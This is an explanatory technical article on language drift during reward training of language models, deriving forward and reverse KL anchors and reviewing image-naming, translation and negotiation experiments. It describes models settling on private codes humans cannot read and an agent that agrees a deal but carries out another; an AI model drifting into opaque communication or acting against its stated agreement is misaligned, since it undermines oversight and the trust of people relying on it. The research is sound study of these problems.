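# Anchoring a model's language to human data during interactive training, and what this has to do with KL divergence

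## How interactive training changes a model's language

In language drift, a language model's output moves away from the human language it first learned when further training rewards results and not wording. Researchers first observed it in small systems that bargained, asked questions about pictures or translated sentences. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies it in today's reasoning models. The usual remedy is anchoring, meaning any training method meant to keep a model's outputs close to a reference distribution of language. Many of these methods amount to limiting a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

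### Two ways of training

A language model is a probability distribution over texts, given a context. The context *c* may be a question, a picture or a French sentence. The model takes it in together with the words so far, and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text:

p(w₁, …, wₙ | c) = p(w₁ | c) · p(w₂ | w₁, c) · … · p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, c)

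To write, the model draws a word from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

Supervised training fits the distribution to text that people wrote. For each word in the human text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word, and each update shifts the model's parameters so as to lower the loss. A word with probability 0.5 costs 0.69, and a word with probability 0.01 costs 4.6. Every word supplies a target, including each "the" and "a". (Minimising this loss also minimises a KL divergence from the data to the model.)

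Interactive training has no target text. The model writes, its words have some effect, and a number comes back. Strub, de Vries and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems*, trained a model to ask yes-no questions about a photograph until a second model guessed which object was the hidden one. The reward was 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. In the bargaining task of Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal*, two agents chat about how to divide some books, hats and balls, and each one's reward is the value of the items it ends up with. For reasoning models, Sullivan and Koller analyse a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward on a prompt *x* is then the probability of the correct answer *y*, summed over every reasoning text *z* that might come before it:

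Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

In this sum, a text *z* that no person could read counts as much as a readable one if the two are equally probable and equally likely to end in the right answer.

Models are trained interactively because imitation alone makes them poor players. Lewis and colleagues found that negotiators trained only with supervision wrote fluently but gave in too easily. In the photograph game, reward training raised the questioner's score on new pictures from 45.0% to 62.0% of human performance. Supervised training still has to come first, because a model that starts by choosing random words from a vocabulary of nearly 5,000 is very unlikely to produce a useful question. The partner is usually another model, since people are too slow and expensive for thousands of rounds.

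### The sender-receiver game

Most experiments on drift use some version of a game that *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) traces back to the philosopher David Lewis in 1969. A sender sees something that a receiver cannot identify alone, such as which of several pictures is the target. The sender writes a message, the receiver acts on it, and both earn the same reward. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) defines the single-turn game as an observation *o*, a message *m* = s(*o*), an action *a* = r(*m*) and a reward R(*o*, *a*). The message affects the reward only through the action it leads to.

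Suppose the sender begins to write "dog" for every cat and "cat" for every dog. If the receiver makes the same swap, it picks the same pictures as before and the reward does not change. Ten words can be assigned as labels in 3,628,800 ways, and English is only one of them. All earn the same reward as long as the sender and receiver use the same one. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) extends this to any channel where sending a message carries no penalty. Permuting the symbols and adapting the receiver to match preserves the payoff, but pairs with different permutations cannot understand each other. Supervised training starts both models with English, but the reward does not correct them if they drift away from it.

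A model's language can move away from human language during interactive training for two reasons. The first is that models start out imperfect. In a toy version of the game, Lu and colleagues had a sender name the five properties of an object, one word for each, and a receiver reconstruct the object. After supervised training, both the words and the reconstructions were right about 65% of the time. The pair can repair a misunderstanding if the sender learns the right word or the receiver learns the wrong one, and the reward is the same either way. After reward training, the reconstructions were right more often than the words, so the receiver was recovering some objects from incorrect messages. The second reason is that human language contains much that a narrow task does not need.

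The clearest example of how far this can go is a pair of models that started with no human language. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a sender and receiver from scratch to pick one of two similar pictures. The pair succeeded 98% of the time, but human receivers given the same messages were right half the time, which is chance. The problem also occurs outside language. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) describes "inhuman" strategies as the typical product of self-play in complex environments.

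Freezing one of the two models limits changes to the language, because a frozen receiver keeps interpreting "cat" as it did before, but it does not prevent them. Lewis and colleagues froze one negotiator after finding that updating both led away from human language. Strub and colleagues froze both of their questioner's partners, yet reward training still reduced the number of different words in its sampled questions from 2,893 to 1,194. Its questions averaged 4.0 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 7.1 for the supervised model when that model searched for its most probable question. Some of this narrowing was good strategy, since the questioner came to favour the kinds of question its partner could answer correctly.

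In all these games, each word is a discrete choice, so ordinary differentiation cannot carry the error from the receiver's action back to the sender's parameters. Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE instead sample a message, then raise or lower its log-probability in proportion to how far the reward is above or below a baseline. The Gumbel straight-through estimator adds random noise to the words' log-probabilities and sends the receiver the top-scoring word, but computes the gradient as if the sender had sent a mixture of words weighted by their noisy scores. Drift appears with both methods, so it is not specific to either.

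### Three kinds of drift

Lu and colleagues sort drift into structural, semantic and functional, adapting a taxonomy from Lazaridou and colleagues.

Structural drift is damage to grammar and fluency. The usual example is "is it a cat?" shrinking to "is cat?". In the photograph game, the reward-trained questioner actually produced "Is a glove?" and "Is an umbrella?", which are still easy to follow. Worse cases are hard to follow, such as a message from the speaker in Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game that began "it is camping camping" and kept repeating itself.

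Semantic drift is a change in a word's meaning. The clearest case comes from *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019), in which one model translated French into English and a second translated that English into German, with a reward only for the German. In one run, the first model wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 sentences where the human English had "child", although nothing in the training data connects the two words. The second model had adapted, and it translated "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken" into a correct German sentence about a child sitting on a rock. Another message from the same study, "a old teaching" for an old man, has become the standard illustration of semantic drift.

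In functional drift, an agent's actions stop matching its messages. Lu and colleagues give the example of an agent that agrees on a deal and then carries out a different trade. The rules of *Deal or No Deal* could allow this. After the conversation, each agent separately states the agreed division, and both score zero if their statements differ. The rules would not penalise a pair whose statements matched each other but contradicted the conversation.

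Lazaridou and colleagues had called their third type pragmatic drift and defined it a little differently, as a mismatch between how the speaker and a human interpret a message. To isolate it, they limited the speaker to captions people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. The speaker and the machine receiver, which trained together, still settled on a private code. In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", although Mike had a hat in both pictures. The human receiver had to guess, but the machine receiver picked correctly. When reward training could also change how the two models processed images, the machine receiver's success rose from 88% to 96%, while the human's fell from 92% to 88%.

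### Four measures

The translation game makes drift easy to measure, because a human English version of every sentence exists alongside the French and the German.

The first measure is the task score, which is the quality of the German here and the share of correct choices in picture games. The second compares the intermediate English with the human English using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a machine translation and a human one. BLEU needs a human reference for every message, gives good paraphrases lower scores, and is sensitive to length. During reward training in the experiment of Lee and colleagues, the sender was not rewarded for ending its sentences and kept repeating words. This alone would have made the score very low, so they capped each English message at the length of its French source.

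The other two measures are both negative log-likelihoods (NLL), meaning minus the log of the probability that a model gives to a text. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, report them side by side, and it is easy to mix them up:

- NLL of the model's text: the average of −log p_LM(m), where the trained model wrote *m* and a separate language model p_LM scores it.
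- NLL of human text, which they call RealNLL: the average of −log q(h | c), where a person wrote *h* and the trained model *q* scores it.

A low value on the first measure means that the model's writing looks like ordinary English, though it may not convey the intended meaning. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a sender that should convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" writes "democracy is a political system". A low value on the second measure means that the model could still have written what people write.

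Two invented senders show how much the two measures can differ. One answers every French sentence with "a man is standing". A separate language model gives that sentence a high probability, so the first NLL is very low, but the sender gives almost no probability to the real translations, so the second is very high. The other sender writes like a person nine times in ten and produces gibberish the tenth time. Human text loses only a tenth of its probability under this sender, which adds about 0.1 to the second measure. If the gibberish has an NLL of 400, the first measure rises by about 40. A figure of 400 is realistic, because one speaker's messages in the picture game averaged 442 after reward training with no anchor, compared with about 9 for the captioning model it started from.

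The measures have also diverged in practice. Seeded iterated learning, a method in which a model imitates text from a reward-trained copy of itself, improved the first NLL by 11% in the translation game. In the follow-up study, Lu and colleagues found that its RealNLL was much higher than that of a rival method that kept human text in its training data.

A rise in the second measure doesn't always mean the language has got worse, either. Lewis and colleagues tracked a related measure, perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per word. On human negotiation messages, it rose from 5.47 to 5.86 after reward training. They warn that this may reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse language. For example, a model that has learned to hold out in negotiations will assign a lower probability to a human's early concession.

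None of the four tests detects a case like "Mike has a hat". To detect such cases, Lazaridou and colleagues compared the success of machine and human receivers. This test requires human participants and is the most expensive.

### What a model can be anchored to

The most direct way to anchor a model's language is to keep training it on human text during interactive training. The supervised loss on that text is added to the reward loss, giving L = L_reward + α · L_supervised, where the weight α sets how much the human text counts. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes the two parts as constraints on the language, which must fit the human examples and earn a high reward. Many policies can satisfy both constraints, though fewer do as the number of human examples grows. In the paper's experiments, fifty agents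 trained with 10,000 human examples from different random starting points still made different predictions for many of the same pictures.

Training can also keep a model close to a frozen copy of itself made before the reward phase. Lazaridou and colleagues do this by penalizing the KL divergence between the two models' distributions. This requires no human text during the reward phase, but the penalty also keeps the model close to any mistakes the copy has left over from supervised training.

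The remaining option is to train the model on text from a teacher. In seeded iterated learning, a copy of the model trains on reward for a while and then writes messages for the task. The original learns to imitate those messages with an ordinary supervised loss, and the process repeats with a new copy. The reference changes each round, since each new teacher has already had some reward training. The method relies on the imitation step to pass on the regular parts of the teacher's language and lose the odd ones. It uses no human text after the start, unless the teacher's training includes a supervised loss on a human corpus, as in the combined method of Lu and colleagues.

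## Why minimising KL from the data means maximising its expected log-likelihood

The expected supervised loss on human text equals the KL divergence from the distribution of human text to the model, plus a constant, so an update that lowers the loss lowers the divergence by the same amount. The usual penalty in reward training swaps the two distributions. The swapped divergence does not reduce to a likelihood, and a reward-trained model can end up with quite different language depending on which divergence anchors it.

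### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL

Let p be the distribution of messages that people write in some context, and q the model's distribution in the same context. All logarithms here are natural. The quantity −log p(m) measures how surprising the message *m* is under p, and entropy is its average when people do the writing:

H(p) = −Σ_m p(m) log p(m)

If people always write the same caption for a picture, the entropy is 0. If they choose evenly between two captions, it is log 2, or 0.69. Cross-entropy keeps the human writers but scores their messages with the model:

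H(p, q) = −Σ_m p(m) log q(m)

The KL divergence is the difference between the two, which is the extra surprise that comes from using q where p is correct:

KL(p‖q) = H(p, q) − H(p) = Σ_m p(m) log [p(m) / q(m)]

This difference is never negative. Because log x is at most x − 1, the sum of p(m) log [q(m)/p(m)], which is the negative of KL, is at most the sum of q(m) − p(m) over the messages people write, and that sum is at most zero. KL is zero only when the distributions are equal, and it is infinite if people sometimes write a message that the model gives probability zero. Swapping p and q generally changes the value, so KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

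### From KL to log-likelihood

Splitting the logarithm of the ratio gives the main identity:

KL(p‖q) = −H(p) − E_p[log q(m)]

Here E_p means the average over messages that people write. Training changes the model's parameters, and so q, but it doesn't change p, so H(p) is constant. The model with the lowest KL(p‖q) is therefore the one with the highest expected log-likelihood on human text. KL(p‖q) and the negative expected log-likelihood also have the same gradient at every step of training. Lambert (2026) uses this derivation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to equate supervised fine-tuning with minimising "forward" KL, the common name for the direction with the data first.

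Nobody knows the entropy of human negotiation or of English captions, so the KL itself usually stays unknown. We can still estimate the difference in KL between two models on the same data, because the entropy cancels. Lewis and colleagues measured a rise in perplexity on human messages from 5.47 to 5.86, which means that their model's KL from the human data grew by an estimated log(5.86/5.47), or 0.069, per word.

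In practice a corpus supplies N messages and not the distribution p. Replace p with the empirical distribution p̂, which gives each message in the corpus a probability of 1/N. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes out the result:

KL(p̂‖q) = −H(p̂) − (1/N) Σᵢ log q(mᵢ)

The last term is the average loss that a training program computes. A model could bring this KL to zero by memorising the corpus and giving every other sentence probability zero, but it could then never write anything new. Neural networks can do better because they represent similar contexts in similar ways, so what they learn in one context carries over to others. Loss on text held out of training measures how well they generalise.

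When the model writes in response to a context *c*, the identity holds for each context separately, and training averages over the contexts in the corpus:

E_c[KL(p(·|c)‖q(·|c))] = −E_c[H(p(·|c))] − E_{c,m}[log q(m|c)]

The first term on the right is the average entropy of human messages given the context, and it is again a constant. A context that makes up half the corpus gets half the weight.

There is also a version for single words, because KL splits up word by word just as the log-probability of a message does:

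KL(p‖q) = Σ_t E_{w₁…wₜ₋₁ ~ p}[KL(p(·|w₁…wₜ₋₁)‖q(·|w₁…wₜ₋₁))]

At each position *t*, the formula compares the human and model distributions over the next word. As Aboulalaâ puts it, fitting whole texts is the same as fitting all of these next-word distributions at once, each weighted by how often its context occurs. The subscript on the expectation matters for anchoring because it specifies that the words before position *t* always come from a person.

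### The opposite direction

With the model first, the same algebra gives:

KL(q‖p) = −H(q) − E_q[log p(m)]

Both terms now change as the model trains, because the entropy is the model's own and the average is over messages the model writes. Training can lower the second term by making the model write only the most probable human sentence, while the entropy term favours spreading probability over many sentences. *Explorative Modeling* (2026) finds that an objective like the second term alone drifts towards collapse, because the model can narrow its own distribution, and that it needs an added entropy bonus to become a true KL divergence.

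This also explains why the two NLL measures of drift can disagree. The NLL of human text is H(p, q), which is the data-to-model KL plus a constant. The NLL of the model's text under a separate language model is H(q, p_LM), which is the model-to-reference KL without its entropy term. The sender that always writes "a man is standing" does well on the second measure because it does not measure the loss of variety.

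KL(q‖p) also requires log p(m) for messages the model has just generated, but a corpus offers only samples from p, not the probability of an arbitrary new sentence. *Triple-to-Text* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem while training a model to turn database facts into sentences. It fits a second model, the "judger", to human sentences by maximum likelihood, then minimises the KL from the generator to the judger. The frozen copy in reward training has the same role. A likelihood term needs no second model because it can use human text directly.

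The raw corpus can't serve as the reference, because KL(q‖p̂) would be infinite. The corpus's empirical distribution p̂ gives probability zero to every sentence the corpus does not contain, while a neural language model q gives every sentence positive probability.

### Two models that the directions rank differently

Suppose people describe a picture in three ways. They write "a cat on a mat" 49% of the time, "a cat lying on a mat" 49% of the time, and, in haste, "cat cat mat" 2% of the time. Two imperfect models describe the same picture.

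| | "a cat on a mat" | "a cat lying on a mat" | "cat cat mat" | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (p) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Model a | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Model b | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

Model a writes well but has almost stopped producing one of the two human captions. Model b still produces both, but it writes gibberish a third of the time. Data-to-model KL is much lower for b, and model-to-reference KL is slightly lower for a.

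Most of model a's 1.58 comes from the lost caption, which contributes 0.49 × log(0.49/0.01), or 1.91. The first caption lowers the total by 0.34. The lost caption hardly matters when the model comes first, because the model writes it only one time in a hundred and its term has a weight of 0.01. Model b's result depends mostly on the gibberish, which contributes 0.33 × log(0.33/0.02), or 0.93, with the model first. With the data first, the gibberish contributes −0.06, and b's divergence is positive only because the gibberish takes probability from the good captions.

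A training program that computes only the supervised loss would rank the models in the same order as KL from the data. Model a's expected loss is 1.26 higher than model b's, which is exactly the difference between their KLs from the data, 1.58 and 0.32.

The contrast is sharper if people never write "cat cat mat" and write the two captions equally often. Model b's data-to-model KL is then still modest, at 0.40, but its model-to-reference KL is infinite.

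Textbooks call the data-first direction mass-covering or mode-covering, and the model-first direction mode-seeking, where a mode is a cluster of probable outputs. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains the second name by noting that an average over the model's own samples penalises words that are unlikely under the reference but ignores modes the model never samples. These names describe tendencies that don't always hold. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) analyses students trained to imitate a teacher model and finds that model-first KL usually makes the student less varied than its teacher. But when the teacher's distribution is nearly flat, the analysis shows that the two directions become equivalent and both make the student more varied. Its experiments with large language models found no such increase on average.

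If q can match p exactly, both directions of KL have the same optimum, since each reaches its minimum of zero only when q equals p. The direction matters when q can't match p, which may happen because the model is too small or because a reward in interactive training pushes the model towards a different distribution.

### Adding a reward

Let r(m) be the expected reward for sending message m in a fixed context. In a game, this reward depends on what the receiver has learned, so the formulas below describe the sender's best policy against a receiver that has stopped changing. They also assume that the sender can represent any distribution.

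With a likelihood term of weight α, training maximises

Σ_m q(m) r(m) + α Σ_m p(m) log q(m)

At the maximum, no small transfer of probability from one message to another can raise the total. Every message in use must therefore offer the same marginal gain λ, which means r(m) + α p(m)/q(m) = λ. Solving for q gives

q(m) = α p(m) / (λ − r(m)) wherever p(m) is positive,

where λ is the value that makes all the probabilities sum to one. The same formula appears in research on game-playing programs. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that the search in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, approximately follows it, with the program's initial guess about good moves in the place of p. The paper also proves that λ is no larger than the highest reward plus α, so a simple search by halving finds it quickly.

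A message that people never write has p(m) = 0, so its marginal gain is just r(m). It gets no probability unless r(m) reaches λ, in which case it gets whatever probability is left over from the messages people do write.

With a model-to-reference penalty of weight β, training maximises

Σ_m q(m) r(m) − β KL(q‖p)

The same argument about small transfers now makes r(m) − β log [q(m)/p(m)] equal for all messages, and the solution is

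q(m) = p(m) exp(r(m)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(m) exp(r(m)/β) over all messages. The reward multiplies the reference probability, and zero times anything is zero.

If every message earns the same reward, both formulas reduce to q = p, however small the weights. This is encouraging for anchoring, because much drift is in features of language that don't affect the reward. But once the two models have started to drift together, those features may begin to affect it.

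In the example where the sender and receiver have begun to swap "cat" and "dog", people always write "cat" for a picture of a cat, so p = (1, 0) over the two words. The receiver has learned the swapped code and picks the right picture only when it reads "dog", so r = (0, 1). With a likelihood term of weight 0.5, the sender's best policy is to write each word half the time. That policy scores 0.5 + 0.5 × log 0.5, or 0.15, compared with 0 for always writing "cat". Writing "dog" nine times in ten would earn more reward but score −0.25 overall, because "cat" would become too improbable. With the penalty instead, the sender always writes "cat" for every positive β, because the reward only multiplies the reference's probabilities, and the reference gives "dog" a probability of zero.

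That result requires the reference to assign a probability of exactly zero, which no neural reference model does. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every option some probability, so does the best policy under the penalty. It then matters how improbable the undesirable message is under the reference.

In the three-caption example, suppose "cat cat mat" earns a reward of 1, the two good captions earn nothing, and both α and β are 0.1. The good captions together keep 9.8% of the probability with the likelihood term, but 0.2% with the penalty. Both models now write mostly gibberish. The penalty does worse because, at this weight, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of "cat cat mat" by e¹⁰, about 22,000, which easily overcomes its reference probability of 2%.

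Now suppose the reference probability of the gibberish is one in a million. The gibberish falls to 2.2% of the model's output under the penalty but stays at 90% under the likelihood term. This is because the penalty depends on how unusual a message is, while the likelihood term has nearly the same effect whether people write the message rarely or never.

The likelihood term sets a lower bound on the probability of each human message. Because of the upper limit on λ, a message whose reward is Δ below the best available keeps at least a fraction α/(α + Δ) of its human probability. For a weight of 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, that fraction is one eleventh. The corresponding bound under the penalty is exp(−Δ/β), or about one part in 22,000 for the same weight and gap.

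However, the floor is not high. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies reasoning models that settle on a single strategy during reward training. It shows that if every alternative earns at least Δ less than the best strategy, the alternatives together keep at most α/Δ times their original share. It concludes that a data-first KL term cannot prevent collapse when the reward gap is large compared with α.

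### The penalty as Bayesian inference

The optimum under the penalty has the form of Bayes' rule. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the original language model as a prior and the exponentiated reward as evidence. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives a posterior, the updated distribution over texts.

Their proof introduces a yes-or-no variable that is 1 when a text is satisfactory. They assume rewards of zero or less, so that exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability of satisfaction. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, for example, then the posterior is the distribution of the original model's texts, given that they are inoffensive. Training usually cannot reach this posterior exactly, because it may lie outside what the network can represent, so it looks for the closest distribution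 it can find. The training objective makes this precise, since it equals

β log Z − β KL(q‖q*)

where q* is the posterior. Maximising reward minus the penalty is therefore the same as minimising a model-first KL, with the posterior in the place of the reference.

On this view, the KL term helps define the target. Reward alone is a poor target because the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or divides it among texts that tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that better exploration or a perfect reward would not help, since people don't want the same text from a model every time, even if it is the best possible one. The posterior keeps the prior's variety wherever the reward doesn't favour one text over another.

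They also argue that the method succeeds because it minimises the divergence, not because it maximises the reward. Their evidence is that reward training degenerates without the KL term, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a data-first KL to a chosen target and is not equivalent to reward training, performs about as well as penalised reward training. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, accordingly treats penalised reward training as a special case of matching a target distribution. The comparison is a good reason to choose a target distribution explicitly, but it doesn't favour either direction of KL, since the two methods used opposite directions and did about equally well.

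The Bayesian reading does not explain the choice of β. In ordinary inference the data determine how strong the evidence is, but here the designer chooses, and the captions showed that a lot can depend on that choice. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such settings. It also does not explain why other researchers found that the reward of chat assistants grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the starting model.

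### Estimating the penalty

A KL between two language models is a sum over infinitely many possible texts, so training programs estimate it. The simplest method, which Lambert describes, samples texts from the model in training and averages log q(m) − log p(m). Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that this estimate is right on average but very noisy, and that it is sometimes negative even though the true KL never is.

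A popular fix, the estimator known as K3, has the value of one KL divergence on average but the gradient of the other. For a word sampled from the model, K3 is w − 1 − log w, where w is the reference probability of that word divided by the model's. It is never negative, and because w averages to 1 over the model's samples, K3 averages to KL(q‖p), as intended. But training uses the gradient, and when a program differentiates K3 with the sampled word held fixed, the −log w term averages to zero and the w term averages to −E_p[∇ log q], which is the gradient of KL(p‖q). *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) lists K3 among the estimators whose value and gradient belong to different divergences, and notes that GRPO, the predominant algorithm for training reasoning models, used it.

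The value of a penalty in this form measures the model-first KL, but training on it minimises the data-first KL at each word. In effect, the penalty is a likelihood term that trains the model to predict the frozen copy's next word after text the model itself has written.

Another choice is whether to apply the penalty to whole texts or to single words. Adding the whole text's log-ratio to the reward penalises each word for the divergence of all the words after it, while a word-level penalty counts only the divergence at that word. Zhang and Ba find that the word-level version works better for reasoning, where texts are long and the reward is reliable.

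The KL direction that gives the best task score is not necessarily the best for keeping language human. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared both directions as penalties when training a small model (1.7 billion parameters) on mathematics. The model-first penalty worked better, probably because the data-first one kept the model's output more varied than the problems required. That extra variety may be what an anchor to human data should preserve.

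### What a likelihood term protects

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the best policy gives some probability to every message in the data. A likelihood term on human captions would heavily penalise model a for letting the probability of "a cat lying on a mat" fall close to zero. This is the right kind of protection if the aim is a model that can still understand and produce what people write.

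Minimising KL from a corpus places no direct constraint on the model's behaviour outside that corpus, a limitation that *Stability as a Liability* (2026) states for supervised training in general. Minimising KL does penalise new messages indirectly, because probabilities sum to one and any probability given to them is taken from human messages. If all the human messages earn the same reward and the best new message earns Δ more, that new message gets zero probability when Δ is below α, and probability 1 − α/Δ when Δ is above α. The penalty is the same for a sensible sentence missing from the corpus as for a string of nonsense, so only the reward distinguishes them.

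This effect is weaker in a real network, because its parameters are shared across many sentences. Training on "a cat on a mat" also makes "a dog on a mat" more likely, even though that sentence never appeared in the data, and raises the probability of ungrammatical strings less. This generalisation depends on the network and the corpus, and the formulas do not guarantee it.

The term also acts only in contexts the corpus contains. If the human captions describe holiday photographs and the game uses medical scans, the objective separates into a likelihood for the photographs and a reward for the scans. A sufficiently flexible model could caption the photographs like a person and use a private code for the scans, without doing worse on either part. An experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025), recounted by Lambert, shows how narrow the effect of supervised training can be. They trained models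 to follow directions through city streets using compass terms such as "north", then tested them with "left" and "right". Supervised training on the compass terms alone cut per-step accuracy on this test from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reward training on the same task raised it to 91.8%.

The context for each word includes the words already written. In the word-by-word formula, those earlier words always come from a person, so a likelihood term supplies no target for what should follow "it is camping camping". A model-to-reference penalty does apply there, since it is computed on the model's own text, but the frozen copy has to predict what follows an opening unlike anything in its training. Lambert describes an objective that includes both terms, and some chat assistants have used it.

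## Image-naming games: a language-model penalty compared with human captions

Games in which a sender describes a picture and a receiver picks it out from others were an early test of both a model-to-reference penalty and a likelihood term on human captions as anchors. Two studies tried both anchors, and the later one also used human receivers. In that study, people understood senders trained with either anchor less well than a captioning model that had no reward training. They understood a sender better than that model only when the sender's underlying captioning model stayed frozen.

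### A penalty towards English

In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) used photographs from COCO, a public collection with human captions. The sender saw one photograph and wrote a message of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. The receiver had to find that photograph among 127 distractors, which the sender never saw. A random guess would succeed less than 1% of the time. The two models started with no language and trained together using the Gumbel straight-through estimator.

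Without any human text, the pair succeeded 95.65% of the time on new photographs. Their code had some structure but wasn't much like English. Messages that began with symbol 5747 described animals, but the symbol had no clear meaning in third place.

To pull the messages towards English, Havrylov and Titov trained a language model p on the captions of half their training photographs, then ran the game on the other half with a penalty. For a photograph *t*, the penalty was

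KL(q(m|t)‖p(m))

where q is the sender. The formula puts the model first, but the paper describes the divergence as running "from the natural language to the learned protocol". Many writers use "from p to q" for KL(p‖q), and on that reading the words reverse the formula. Others, especially in Bayesian statistics, speak of the divergence from a prior to a posterior and write the posterior first. That convention suits this paper, which compares the language model to a prior over messages and the sender to an approximate posterior. The training procedure settles the matter, because it estimates the penalty from a message that the sender writes, and an average over the sender's own messages is a model-first KL.

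Later papers added to the confusion about the direction of the divergence. The 2020 study by Lazaridou and colleagues cites this penalty as the source of its own, which it describes only as a divergence "between" the pretrained and fine-tuned distributions. *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* (Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou, 2021) attributes such a penalty to earlier work, including the 2020 study, and writes it with the pretrained model first. The two directions protect different things, so a verbal description alone is a poor guide to a penalty's effect.

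The penalty greatly reduced success in the game:

| | Success | Updates to converge | Omission score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game without the penalty | 95.65% | 27,600 | 0.193 |
| Game with the penalty | 52.51% | 11,600 | 0.258 |
| Receiver trained on human captions | 52.51% | 16,100 | 0.287 |

The last row has no artificial sender. A receiver learned from photographs and their human captions, then had to find new photographs from human captions. Its success rate exactly ties that of the penalised pair, which is surprising on a test set of more than 40,000 photographs. The paper calls the two rates similar and doesn't comment on the tie.

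The omission score measures how much a message depends on its most important word. The researchers removed each word in turn and recorded how much the receiver's probability for the right photograph fell. The largest fall is the message's score. English scores high because it concentrates information in content words such as "giraffe", so a caption loses little without its "a" or "the". The code that emerged without the penalty scored lowest, and Havrylov and Titov suggest that its symbols work more like letters or syllables than words. Adding the penalty raised the score about two thirds of the way from that level to the score of human captions.

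### Why "red" can mean "blue"

The language model in this penalty doesn't receive the photograph as input, so it can measure how likely "a red car" is as an English caption, but not whether the car is red. Havrylov and Titov acknowledge this and warn that "red" might come to refer to blue, though they don't report a case of this.

The penalty's average over photographs shows what it does constrain. Let q(m) be the overall distribution of the sender's messages, with all the photographs mixed together. Multiplying and dividing by q(m) inside the logarithm gives

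E_t[KL(q(m|t)‖p(m))] = I(t; m) + KL(q(m)‖p(m))

The first term, I(t; m), is the mutual information between photograph and message, which measures how much a message reveals about the photograph. The second term compares the overall mix of messages with English. Changing which messages go with which photographs affects neither term, as long as the mix and the amount of information stay the same.

Suppose half the pictures show a red car and half a blue one, and the language model gives "a red car" and "a blue car" a probability of one half each. Three senders then compare as follows:

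| Sender | Penalty | Captioning loss | Best possible success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the words as people do | 0.69 | 0 | 100% |
| Swaps "red" and "blue" | 0.69 | infinite | 100% |
| Ignores the picture and picks a caption at random | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |

The language-model penalty is the same for the correct sender and the swapped one. The loss on human captions separates them completely, because it measures the probability a sender assigns to the human caption for each picture.

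The two colours aren't interchangeable in real English, and a language model will give "a blue stop sign" a low probability, so the penalty somewhat discourages swapping single words. It does much less to discourage swapping whole captions, such as writing "a man on a surfboard" for every giraffe photograph and the reverse, if the two kinds of photograph are about equally common. The omission score wouldn't reveal such a swap either, because removing "surfboard" would hurt the receiver's performance as much as removing "giraffe" did before the swap.

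The mutual information term also helps explain the fall in success. A sender whose messages reliably single out one photograph in 128 must convey at least log 128, or about 4.85 nats, of information. Its penalty is therefore at least 4.85 even if every message is perfect English, while a sender that ignores the photograph and samples from the language model has no penalty. The penalty thus discourages identifying the photograph, which is the purpose of the game, as well as strange language. The frozen copy used in most reward training avoids this problem because it is given the same context as the model in training.

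How much of the drop came from this conflict depends on the weight of the penalty, which the experiment didn't vary. For this reason, a reviewer of *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017) for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published it, found it hard to conclude much from the result. The reviewer suggested trying several weights and plotting naturalness against success.

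### A captioning loss alongside the game

The second remedy in Havrylov and Titov ties words to pictures directly. The sender trained on human captions for a random 25% of the photographs and played the game on the remaining 75%. The total loss was L_caption + λ · L_game, so here λ weights the game loss rather than the caption loss.

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) used a simpler version of this idea in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*. Their sender spent half its training using single symbols to tell a receiver which of two pictures was the target, and the other half labelling images with 100 ordinary nouns. The pair still succeeded in nearly every game. When the target belonged to one of the labelled categories, the sender chose exactly the right noun 47% of the time, against 1% by chance. The researchers then tested the sender on pictures that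 mostly showed none of the 100 things. People given the sender's word chose the right picture of two in 68% of cases. For example, all ten people who saw "dolphin" correctly chose a picture of the sea.

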